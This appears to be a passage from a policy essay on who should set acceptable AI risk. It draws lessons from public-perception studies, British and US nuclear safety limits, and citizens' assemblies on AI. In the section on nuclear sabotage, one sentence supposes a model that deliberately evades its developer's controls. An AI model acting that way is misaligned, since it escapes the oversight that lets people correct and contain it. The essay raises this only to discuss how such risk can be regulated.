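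The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. There, lambs would eat contaminated grass once and then gradually become clean. But the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so new grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it. The mistake became clear only over the next two years. This mistake about soil does not by itself show that the scientists misjudged what anyone wanted.

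Officials and scientists also made mistakes about farming. Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have very little of this grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and compared the sheep grazing there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

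The officials also misjudged what the farmers needed. The government let farmers sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Farmers had to choose between selling at a loss and keeping animals they might not be able to feed. The scientists told them to wait because contamination would soon fall. Farmers who took this advice had further costs, and they lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period. Lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply, waited for them to become clean, and sold them at a large profit.

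The scientists would have helped the hill farmers more by admitting what they didn't know than by reassuring them. Wynne found that the farmers were used to uncertainty and to changing their plans, and that the scientists' confidence put them off. A representative of the farmers' union joked, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

The farmers and scientists also disagreed about where the caesium had come from. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The authorities had kept much of the story of the fire secret. The scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two forms of caesium, which was about ten to one in material from Sellafield and two to one in fallout from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest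 came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the scientists on this point, many began talking about the fire. The farmers distrusted the new claim because of the earlier secrecy, though the researchers didn't realize at first that this answered their question. A scientist who responded by explaining the physics of the ratio again would not have addressed the farmers' concern about honesty.

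Most of Wynne's evidence comes from the farmers, so it is hard to be sure what the officials believed about them. The farmers were also not reliable on every point. Some accused the scientists of knowing all along that the contamination would last, while others accused them of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance. Both accusations can't be true of the same scientists. Wynne thought both expressed the farmers' sense that outsiders were threatening their identity as skilled specialists. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questioned whether this interpretation adds much. The criticism is fair, since anyone can see that the advice was bad and overconfident without a theory of social identity.

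The farmers are also an unusual public, because they knew more about hill sheep than the scientists did. Some sociologists therefore treat the case as a dispute between two groups of experts, one without formal qualifications. Wynne (2008) replied that such critics misunderstand his work, and asked whether the question was really about expertise or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. The Cumbrian case can't settle this, because the farmers had both expertise and concerns of their own.

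### Tomatoes without genes

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) compared what ordinary people thought about genetically modified food with what people involved in the controversy believed the public thought. Wynne also worked on the Cumbrian study, so the two studies are not independent.

The researchers recruited 55 groups of ordinary citizens, 11 in each of five countries, and held 70 two-hour discussions between September 1998 and October 1999. They tried to exclude anyone who worked in farming or biotechnology. In the first round, the moderator spent about half an hour on food and farming in general before mentioning genetic modification, and gave out little information, so that people would raise whatever mattered to them. The researchers also conducted at least 20 long interviews in each country with people from companies,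 ministries, advisory committees, laboratories and campaign groups. To see what these people assumed about the public, the researchers attended their meetings and read their documents.

The researchers identified ten common beliefs about the public, which they called "myths". These are five of them:

| Common belief | What people said in the groups |
|---|---|
| People object because they don't know the science | They admitted knowing little genetics, but worried more about how companies and regulators behave |
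| People are either for or against modified organisms | Most saw both good and bad in them |
| People demand zero risk | They took uncertainty for granted and objected when institutions denied it |
| People want labels so that they can choose what to eat | They also wanted to boycott companies, and to let authorities trace any harm and withdraw the product |
| People accept medical uses because they benefit personally | They also thought that medicines had better testing and regulation |

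One survey question contributed a lot to the first belief. It asked Europeans whether ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified tomatoes do. In 1999, 35% gave the right answer, 35% gave the wrong one and 30% said they didn't know. Marris and colleagues often heard people in industry and government claim that 70% of the population believed the false statement, which is twice the real figure. The people making this claim had probably counted everyone who said they didn't know as believing it.

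People in the groups wanted to know who would benefit from the new crops, who had decided to develop them, whether regulators were strong enough to control large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Teaching everybody about tomatoes would not have answered these questions. People based their doubts mainly on how institutions had behaved in the past, and often mentioned mad cow disease. Many officials thought that crisis had destroyed public trust, but people in the groups saw it as typical of how the authorities behaved.

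Some environmental and consumer groups also misread the public. They assumed that people cared mainly about their own health, so they focused on health risks and worried that useful medicines would weaken opposition to genetically modified crops.

"Myth" is too strong a word for some of these beliefs. *Biotechnology and the European public* reports a November 1999 survey that found widespread opposition to genetically modified food in much of Europe, but support for medical uses. The focus groups were not a representative sample, so an official who said that most people opposed modified food had better evidence than the researchers. The survey and the focus groups may both be right, because people with mixed feelings still have to pick an answer in a survey.

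The focus groups are more useful for finding out why people objected. The researchers may have partly found what they were looking for, though, since their original proposal suggested that experience of untrustworthy institutions might matter. But they also expected large differences between countries and between groups, and were surprised to find very few.

### Wrong by 36 points

Interviews can show that a belief about the public is common in government, but they are a poor way to measure how wrong it is. Political scientists have measured this by asking politicians to guess poll results. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed candidates for American state legislatures, including sitting members, in October 2014. They asked candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with each of several statements.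 About 1,800 replied, roughly a fifth of those invited. The researchers compared the guesses with a survey of 56,200 Americans, each matched to their home district.

| Policy | Actual support | Average guess | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% | −35.8 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% | −18.5 |
| Abortion always available by choice | 55.3% | 46.0% | −9.3 |
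| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 45.9% | 37.2% | −8.7 |
| Same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% | −7.0 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 43.6% | 47.1% | +3.6 |
| Police questioning of suspected illegal immigrants | 38.2% | 50.1% | +12.0 |

The politicians' errors all made the public look more conservative than it was. On five of the seven policies, their average guess put the majority on the wrong side, though sometimes only narrowly. Republicans accounted for much of the error, but Democrats erred in the same direction. The politicians did know something about how districts differed, because they generally gave higher estimates where support was higher.

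Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians listen too much to the people who contact them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of Congress. But an explanation that depends on American activists can't be complete, because researchers later found that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also think the public is more conservative than it is.

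Part of the error may come from asking politicians for a single percentage. When they draw the whole spread of their constituents' opinions, the bias falls by about half, although most still think the public is more conservative than it is. Furnas found less evidence of a general conservative bias among unelected elites than other researchers had found among politicians. American foreign policy experts and officials instead underestimate how much the public wants the country to engage with the rest of the world. They exaggerate how much ordinary people disagree with them, and on one test they judged public opinion less accurately than the public did.

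Psychologists explain these opposite errors by noting that people tend to project their own views onto those who seem similar to them and to rely on stereotypes about those who seem different. An AI engineer who thinks the public is like her may overestimate how many people share her enthusiasm, while one who thinks the public is easily frightened may overestimate how many want a ban.

Warning people not to project their own views onto the public may not be enough to correct their misjudgments. In *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, Pereira combined six rounds of surveys of Swedish members of parliament with surveys of voters. He argues that politicians misjudge public opinion partly because they hear more from some groups than others, and partly because they project. Encouraging officials not to project made them less likely to overestimate support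 for policies they favored, but no better at telling which side the majority was on.

Politicians make large errors in judging what the public wants, even though they can lose their jobs for it. An official on an AI commission would have less to lose and would probably spend more time with companies and campaigners than with ordinary citizens. That is a reason to expect officials to misjudge public opinion on AI too, but it isn't evidence of how large their mistakes would be.

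### AI experts and everyone else

Surveys have found large differences between AI experts' and the public's views of AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. In addition, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. But similar shares of the two groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

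An earlier study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), compared the views of 400 registered voters and 120 experts who had published papers at leading machine learning conferences. Participants rated 18 possible harms, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilization. Voters thought the harms were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and wanted slower AI development. Both groups considered existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. About 26% of voters and about 15% of experts would have trusted technology companies to manage them. The expert sample was weak because only 1.5% of the 8,000 people invited took part.

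These gaps in attitudes do not show that AI experts misread the public. An expert who is excited about AI may know that few other people are. To find out, researchers would have to ask experts to predict the public's answers, which neither comparison was designed to do. Pew came closest when it asked how often people use AI. Among experts, 79% thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of the public said they did. Even here the experts may have been right, because many people use AI without noticing, for example in spam filters.

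Altman's remark about accepting "some bad things" is not evidence that he misjudged what the public wants either, because he was saying what people should accept and did not claim that most of them would agree.

Researchers could test this properly and fairly cheaply by showing company staff and government officials the questions from a survey such as SARA and asking them to predict the percentages. In SARA, half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe despite the benefits on offer, so an expert who guessed that a tenth would refuse would be off by 40 percentage points. Researchers should also ask experts to predict people's reasons, because officials in the biotechnology dispute could be right that many people objected but wrong about why. They should ask ordinary people to make the same predictions, to see whether experts are any worse than everyone else.

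Without results of that kind, the claim that AI experts misjudge the public rests on analogies with other fields. The analogy with biotechnology seems good, because people could ask almost the same questions about a frontier model as the focus groups asked about modified crops, including who benefits, who decided to build it and who is responsible if it causes harm. A better test of the model's capabilities would do little to address objections to its release on those grounds.

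### What people would want if they knew more

Specialists can reply that predicting polls matters less than judging what people would want if they understood the facts, and that specialists may be better at this than the people themselves. This is sometimes clearly true. If a man refuses a vaccine only because he believes it contains a live virus, a doctor who knows it doesn't can say with some confidence that the man would accept it if he knew that too.

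For AI, a specialist's claim to know what people would want if they were informed is harder to test, because she can explain away any result. If people learn more and come to agree with her, she can say she was right, and if they still disagree, she can say they haven't learned enough. Her claim is testable only if she says beforehand what people need to know to count as informed, without including agreement with her.

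Researchers could then poll a random sample of people, give them information that both supporters and critics of a release regard as fair, and poll them again. A second group, polled twice without receiving the information, would show how much opinion had changed for other reasons. The specialists would write down their predictions before the first poll.

Specialists' predictions of what people will want once they know more would also have to be more accurate than the first poll, since otherwise a legislature could use the poll. Suppose that 80% of people initially support delaying a model, and specialists predict that support will fall to 50% once people know more. If it falls to 60%, the specialists are off by 10 points and the poll by 20. If it falls only to 75%, the specialists are off by 25 points and the poll by 5. Specialists would need to beat the poll on several different questions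 before anyone could rule out luck.

Experts would be unwise to assume that people will accept a technology once they know more about it. Marris and colleagues cite European surveys in which people's knowledge had no simple relationship with their attitude to genetically modified organisms, and other research in which people who knew more were more skeptical or more divided. People who scored high on Bryson Gillette's test of AI knowledge were also more cautious, though none of these findings shows how a given person's views would change after learning more.

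Specialists who could reliably predict informed public opinion would be valuable in an emergency, for instance if a company discovered a dangerous capability in a model already on sale and nobody had time to consult the public. When there is time, a correct prediction is a weaker reason not to ask the public.

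## How nuclear regulators divided the decision

Before the late 1980s, many British experts on industrial risk saw little point in asking the public how much risk to tolerate. Some thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people. Others said openly that ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussing it would lead them to object to things that didn't really bother them. HSE, the British safety regulator, which then also oversaw nuclear power, described these attitudes in the 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE disagreed, and had published numerical limits on the risk of death so that people could debate those limits.

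### From miners to neighbors

The limits grew out of a dispute over a plan by the Central Electricity Generating Board, a state-owned utility, to build a new type of reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985 and reported on it in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987). He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. His reason, as HSE quotes it, was that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

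HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. The highest risk of death that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, as among coalface miners and roofers. HSE made that the limit for workers. It judged that the limit for a member of the public should be at least ten times lower, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Yearly risk of death for one person | Comparable risk | How HSE used it in 1992 |
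|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in the riskiest parts of mining | Limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Dying in a traffic accident | Limit for the public, from any one large plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the safest industries | Benchmark for new nuclear stations |
| 1 in 1 million | Electrocution at home | Level below which HSE would not ask for costly improvements |

The risks in the middle column are mostly matters of record. But no statistic shows that a plant's neighbors should be ten times safer than a miner, rather than three times or a hundred. The starting point also has the same weakness as Starr's method. If a miner takes the only well-paid job in his valley, his choice is little evidence of what risks he finds acceptable and no evidence of his views on nuclear power.

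These limits apply to the risk each person faces, but secondary accounts sometimes apply them to a whole plant. Koessler and colleagues give the British limit for the public as 1 in 10,000 "per plant-year". Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person would allow an average of one death among them every year. The same limit for the whole plant would allow an average of one death every 10,000 years, which makes each neighbor's average risk 1 in 100 million a year.

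HSE also wanted a separate limit on large accidents, so it compared nuclear power with other dangers that Britain had decided to live with, such as the industrial site at Canvey Island and a flood overtopping the Thames Barrier. In 1988 it concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole program of modern reactors would be only just tolerable.

In 1992, HSE replaced the program-wide limit with a limit on the risk of a major accident at each plant. It still thought there must be some maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but it could not say what it was. Nobody knew how risky future designs would be, competing companies might propose them, and the government would have to decide on them one at a time.

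### The limits today

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which became a separate regulator in 2014, keeps HSE's limits for workers and the public in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft also sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on the chance of accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, including those who die of cancer years later.

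Ten sites that only just met this limit would together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, about the level HSE had considered tolerable for the whole country in 1988. A hundred such sites would have a 1 in 1,000 chance, even though each site met the limit.

ONR states that its framework of risk limits has "no legal status". The law instead requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below every limit. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), inspectors assessing high risks start from a cost-to-benefit factor of ten, which was suggested in evidence at the Sizewell inquiry. At that factor, an operator would have to pay up to about £10 million for a measure that prevents £1 million worth of harm.

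The limits matter because nobody may build or run a reactor without a license. The operator calculates the risk and defends the calculation in a safety case, and the regulator's inspectors judge whether the case is good enough. EDF Energy, for example, estimated the risks of a reactor design it wanted to build in Britain and compared them with HSE's targets. If a plant exceeds a limit, ONR considers closing it. The operator may continue only if it can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon. Closing a plant does not always reduce the risk, since a store full of radioactive waste is just as dangerous after the staff stop adding to it.

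### A tenth of one percent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also compared nuclear power with everyday dangers, but it set its limit as a percentage of them. The president nominates its commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The NRC says it published draft safety goals for comment in February 1982, revised them in March 1983 and then evaluated them for two years. The commissioners approved the final version in June 1986, and the NRC issued it that August.

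The general aim was that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). To make this measurable, the NRC said that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbor's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and it applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Kadak's MIT lecture *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making* (2008) gives the distances within which people count as neighbors.

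| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yearly risk for an American in the 1980s | About 5 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Share that a plant may add | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Resulting goal, per person per year | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| People included in the average | Those within 1 mile | Those within 10 miles |

Many industry commenters thought 0.1% was too strict and wanted 1%, but the NRC kept 0.1%. They disagreed about how small an added risk has to be before it stops mattering, so both sides could accept the same accident statistics.

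The American goal for prompt deaths is 200 times stricter than the British limit for the public, but the two figures serve different purposes. The British limit is the risk to the most exposed person at which a regulator considers closing a plant. The American figure is an average over everyone within a mile, so some of them could face a higher risk. The American goals never became a regulation, and NRC staff have used them mainly to decide whether improvements to existing plants are worth requiring. In that respect, they are closer to the British level of 1 in a million.

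Because the limit on a reactor's added risk is a percentage of the ordinary risk of accidental death, it falls when cars become safer, even though the reactor has not changed.

### How far the public decided

| Task | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the number | HSE officials, with outside advisers | The NRC |
| Object to it | Anyone who sent comments, and participants in the next public inquiry | Anyone who sent comments, including the industry |
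| Approve it | HSE and the commission that oversaw it | The NRC's commissioners |
| Estimate a plant's risk | The operator | Operators and NRC staff |
| Check the estimate | Government inspectors | NRC staff |

Specialists did most of this work. The commission that oversaw HSE had members representing employers, workers, local authorities and the public, but neither country put the number to a vote. Ordinary people could read the published figure and object to it.

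The consultation came too late for people to use the limits to argue against Sizewell B before ministers decided. Hansard (1987), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in January 1987 the MP Simon Hughes asked whether the consultation could take place before the House of Commons debated Layfield's report. The government approved the station that March, but HSE didn't publish its document until February 1988, with comments due by 6 May (Hansard, 1988). Britain also had dozens of reactors running already. HSE described the risk from them as one that "exists and is accepted", although nobody had asked the people living nearby whether they accepted it.

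The next inquiry is better evidence for the British approach. After HSE had published its limits, Michael Barnes, a barrister, examined a proposal for another station, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. HSE gave evidence, and the inquiry closely examined the document that set out the limits. Barnes concluded that no member of the public should face a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year from the new station, a limit ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE adopted his figure as the benchmark for all new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

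Barnes's change was less of a burden on the industry than it seems. HSE accepted the stricter figure partly because a new station could broadly achieve it, and estimated that most people living near a plant faced a risk of only about 1 in a million. Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE reasonably declined to make that a standard, because an operator could lower the average simply by counting more people who were never exposed to radiation.

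HSE set limits on risk but left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits against the risks and decide whether Britain should have nuclear power. It wrote that judgments about tolerability were not for experts alone. This division is sensible, but it gives the public less say than it appears to, because officials set the level of danger above which Parliament could not approve a power station. Critics of the AI companies also want a say in setting that limit for AI.

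### The same arrangement for AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of labor for AI. Developers would map the steps by which a system could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is. Independent experts would audit the work. Regulators would then compare the results with limits society set in advance and decide whether to certify the system for release. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which also scored the companies' safety frameworks.

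Suppose a government borrowed ONR's figure for large accidents, and ruled that no model may add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 100 people. A developer estimates that ten groups a year will attempt such an attack, that its model raises each group's chance of building a weapon by 2 in 10,000, and that one weapon in ten would kill that many people. The added risk is

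10 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year.

That is 20 times the limit. The developer could still release the model if safeguards removed 95% of the added risk. The regulator could not have learned this from a capability test alone, and Touzet and colleagues complain that developers mostly stop at such tests.

The calculation is weak because nobody knows its three inputs well. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 5. A developer that wants to release its model will be tempted to choose the lower figures. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the arguments against risk thresholds. Auditors would struggle to correct for it without better data of their own.

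Nuclear engineers have more data to work with, because they can record how often pumps and valves fail and then combine the results. If each of two safety systems fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, both will fail once in every million, provided the failures are independent. HSE warned that software failures often aren't independent, because programmers who work separately on the same problem tend to make similar mistakes. Similarly, a developer that protects a model with two filters trained on similar data can't simply multiply their failure rates.

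Human error was harder to estimate, and HSE allowed for it by judging that it would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold. Nobody can yet set a similar limit for what AI assessors have left out. Touzet and colleagues accept that developers lack a full account of how their systems work, because the internal structure comes from training rather than design. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, combine probabilities with firm guarantees that certain events will not happen. AI developers can't offer many such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems whose safety can be proved.

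There have been few past incidents with frontier AI systems, and participants in the OECD's workshop on thresholds pointed out that these systems are also general-purpose. Assessors can't list everything people will do with them, whereas a reactor makes electricity in one place.

The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed numerical limits on reactor accidents in 1967, when commercial nuclear power was about a decade old. British and American regulators did not publish their limits until about 30 years after the first commercial stations opened, following the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Some participants' reply that nuclear power was once new too is therefore only partly right. The history shows that people can usefully argue about a limit before they can measure risk well, but it offers less support for letting an early estimate decide whether a product goes on sale.

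ONR's practice is a more serious obstacle than novelty. It does not use its numerical framework for sabotage or theft, because an "intelligent adversary" plans around defenses rather than failing at a steady rate like a valve. ONR judges those threats qualitatively, from the government's assessment of who might attack and how attractive the target is. The worked example above involves this kind of threat. A regulator that followed the nuclear example would use numerical limits for AI accidents, such as a system's errors in a hospital, and would be much more cautious about using them for terrorism. A model that deliberately evaded its developer's controls would also be closer to an adversary than to a faulty valve.

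Limits on individual risk would also work badly for a danger that could kill everyone at once. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction gives each person the same yearly chance of dying, which is just within the British limit for the public. Over 75 years that adds up to about 0.75%. HSE would not have accepted this, since it considered individual limits inadequate for large accidents and wanted those treated more strictly, but someone who copied only the best-known British figure would allow it. The NRC's goal would limit the same risk to 1 in 2 million a year, although the NRC set that goal for people who live within a mile of a reactor.

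An AI regulator would also face the problem that HSE could not solve in 1992. Reactors are slow to build and easy to count, but competing AI companies release models one at a time, and nobody knows what the next generation will be able to do. A limit on each model would let the total risk grow with every release, just as the British limit on each site lets it grow with every new site. For AI, a limit on the whole industry seems necessary, even though the regulator would then have to decide how much of the permitted risk each company may use.

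The nuclear example is more encouraging about speed, because regulators can make quick decisions about products even if the public argument about the limit is slow, as long as they have enough staff and the legal power to refuse a license. The Sizewell hearings lasted more than two years, and the American goals took more than four years to get from draft to final version. No AI company could wait that long for a decision on each model, but a limit can be reused. Inspectors have applied the British limit of 1 in 10,000 to one plant after another since 1988, through many changes in reactor design.

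Touzet and colleagues leave the limit to "democratic deliberation" but don't say how to conduct it. If governments copy the nuclear regulators, officials will propose a numerical limit and invite comments. Companies will have staff whose job is to reply, while most of the public at risk will never hear about the proposal.

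## Putting the question to informed citizens

A government could randomly choose some of the people at risk, pay them to study the proposal for several days and ask what limit they would set. Organizers may call this deliberative process a citizens' jury, panel or assembly, depending on its size. Unlike poll respondents, participants have time to learn about the question and argue with one another before they answer.

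### What the members do

Organizers usually begin by inviting a large random sample of households. They then draw a smaller group by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members read a briefing, which people on different sides of the question should check first. They question experts, then meet in small groups to discuss what they have learned, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating. Finally, they vote on recommendations and explain them in a report.

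In a citizens' assembly, experts present evidence and answer questions but don't vote. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 blog post, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying how much risk a society should bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed and specialized knowledge and might mean showing members dangerous information.

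The method of combining citizens' answers can matter as much as their discussion. Suppose 100 citizens each state the largest increase in the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack that they would accept from a new model. Twenty would accept none, 25 would accept one in a million, 35 would accept one in 100,000 and 20 would accept one in 1,000. The 20 most tolerant answers pull the average up to about one in 4,900, which the other 80 citizens would consider too dangerous. The median is one in 100,000. It would beat each of the other limits in a head-to-head vote, provided citizens prefer the limits nearest their own.

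### Analysis and deliberation

The usual justification for mixing expert analysis with public discussion comes from *Understanding Risk* (1996), by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government. In 1983 the council had told agencies to distinguish between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. The 1996 committee thought this often led to competent answers to the wrong question.

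The committee used "analysis" to mean rigorous methods of answering factual questions, such as experiments and statistics, and "deliberation" to mean discussion in which people raise and consider issues together. The two should alternate, with deliberation shaping what the analysts study and their results informing further deliberation. For example, if analysts calculate the cancer risk from an incinerator for an average adult, and a resident asks about children who eat fish from the river, the analysts then have to assess the risk to those children too.

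This partly addresses the problem of value judgments inside technical estimates. If AI testers report that a model barely helps beginners make a weapon, a citizen can ask whether it would help a trained biologist, and the testers can find out before anyone votes. The committee wanted interested and affected people to take part throughout, but it left the final decision to the responsible agency.

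### What citizens have been asked about AI

In October 2023 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes held the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, which Brookings describes as the country's first national deliberative event on AI. Zhang (2024) writes in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that 40 randomly selected residents of 21 states met by video for eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. According to George Washington University's *Public opinion on AI*, the participants were paid and considered AI in public administration, health care, search and face recognition.

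More members wanted to hold developers and the organizations using AI responsible for harm than wanted to hold individual users responsible. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who was accountable. The members came to agree that a system that violates someone's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". A test of accuracy would miss this harm. Zhang urged agencies to try such assemblies, but her account mentions no decision that changed because of this one.

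The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that experiments with public input into technology, ran a larger and quicker exercise with OpenAI in June 2023. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on several characteristics, ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public. They saw two statements at a time, chose the one they preferred, and could add their own. CIP wrote 92 of the final 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five.

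The highest-ranked statement was that people should understand AI systems and avoid relying too heavily on what they don't understand. A call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild" came last. When CIP grouped the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance came first. Misuse was the highest-ranked specific danger, and advanced AI, which included systems "taking over", came sixth.

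This exercise was closer to a poll than to deliberation, since only six participants joined a discussion with OpenAI. CIP removed statements that nobody could act on, such as a participant's view that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing such statements is defensible when the aim is to choose safety tests, but in a process about acceptable risk it would exclude one of the main answers. OpenAI attended the discussion and responded to the findings, as it had promised. It agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation and described work already under way, but announced no specific change.

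In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews exercises run by other companies. Anthropic and CIP collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the principles in a model it released. In January 2026, however, Anthropic published new principles written by a small internal team with advice from a few outside experts. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and later held two forums on chatbots, each with more than 1,000 people. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum on AI agents that involved six companies,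 including Meta and Microsoft.

Public bodies and universities have run smaller processes. In Ireland, a patients' organization convened 24 people between September and December 2024. They made 25 recommendations on AI in health care and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents alongside a survey of 734 people. Their concerns included cyberattacks, faked videos and privacy. About 150 randomly selected EU citizens made 23 recommendations after a three-month panel on democracy that also discussed AI. The European Commission will use them to "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for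 democracy*.

Participants in these exercises don't appear to have been asked to set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and no company or government had to follow the results. Ireland may hold a larger exercise. A parliamentary committee there called for a national citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology in December 2025 and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Campaigners for a Citizens' Track on AI also want public deliberation to inform the UN's AI talks. Their report, as summarized by the Social Science Research Council, calls on the people building international AI governance to include "docking points", where officials would have to consider citizens' conclusions.

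### Advice and authority

Ovadya and colleagues propose "Democracy Levels," a scale for how much power an organization has given away, modeled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The right-hand column below applies the scale to a company's limit on AI risk.

| Level | What citizens do | What it would mean for a limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company sets the limit alone |
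| L1 | Advise | The company consults citizens when it likes and interprets their advice as it likes |
| L2 | Write a decision | The citizens' limit takes effect unless the company rejects or amends it under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Bind | The limit takes effect if it is feasible, and the company can't veto it |
| L4 | Bind, on a set trigger | The company must convene citizens whenever, say, a model reaches a capability threshold |
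| L5 | Control the process | Citizens' bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums, and arguably Anthropic's exercise, at L1. CIP's work with OpenAI seems to belong there too, since OpenAI promised only a reply. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual social media posts, because Meta has to obey, but its members are not a representative sample. The scale measures only how much power a body has, so a company could reach a high level by obeying a badly chosen panel. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately and warn against binding an organization to a poorly made decision.

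They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out and its effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release.

Governments can also give citizens less authority than they promised. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens spent seven sessions working out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly, and made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to submit their work "without a filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct implementation. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) recounts that most of the proposals never took effect in their original form, and that the law that followed weakened several of the main ones. The citizens had expected a level of authority near L3 but got one closer to L1.

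### Whether people learn or just change their minds

There is good evidence that deliberation changes people's views. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five divisive issues, and put the same questions to a control group. They reported in 2021 that the participants' views had changed a good deal and that the parties had moved closer together. The effect may be smaller when people already know the arguments. In an experiment around New Haven, Connecticut, which Cynthia Farrar and colleagues published in 2010, deliberation barely changed opinion on a familiar dispute over an airport but changed it much more on an obscure question about sharing tax revenue between towns. An assembly on AI held five years from now might therefore change fewer minds than one held today.

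It is harder to show that people change their views because they have learned something. At the end of Zhang's assembly, nearly all the members said they could explain what AI is and does. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge, so a test would be better evidence. David Sanders (2012) found that opinions shifted during a European exercise with 348 participants, but none of the five explanations he tested was convincing.

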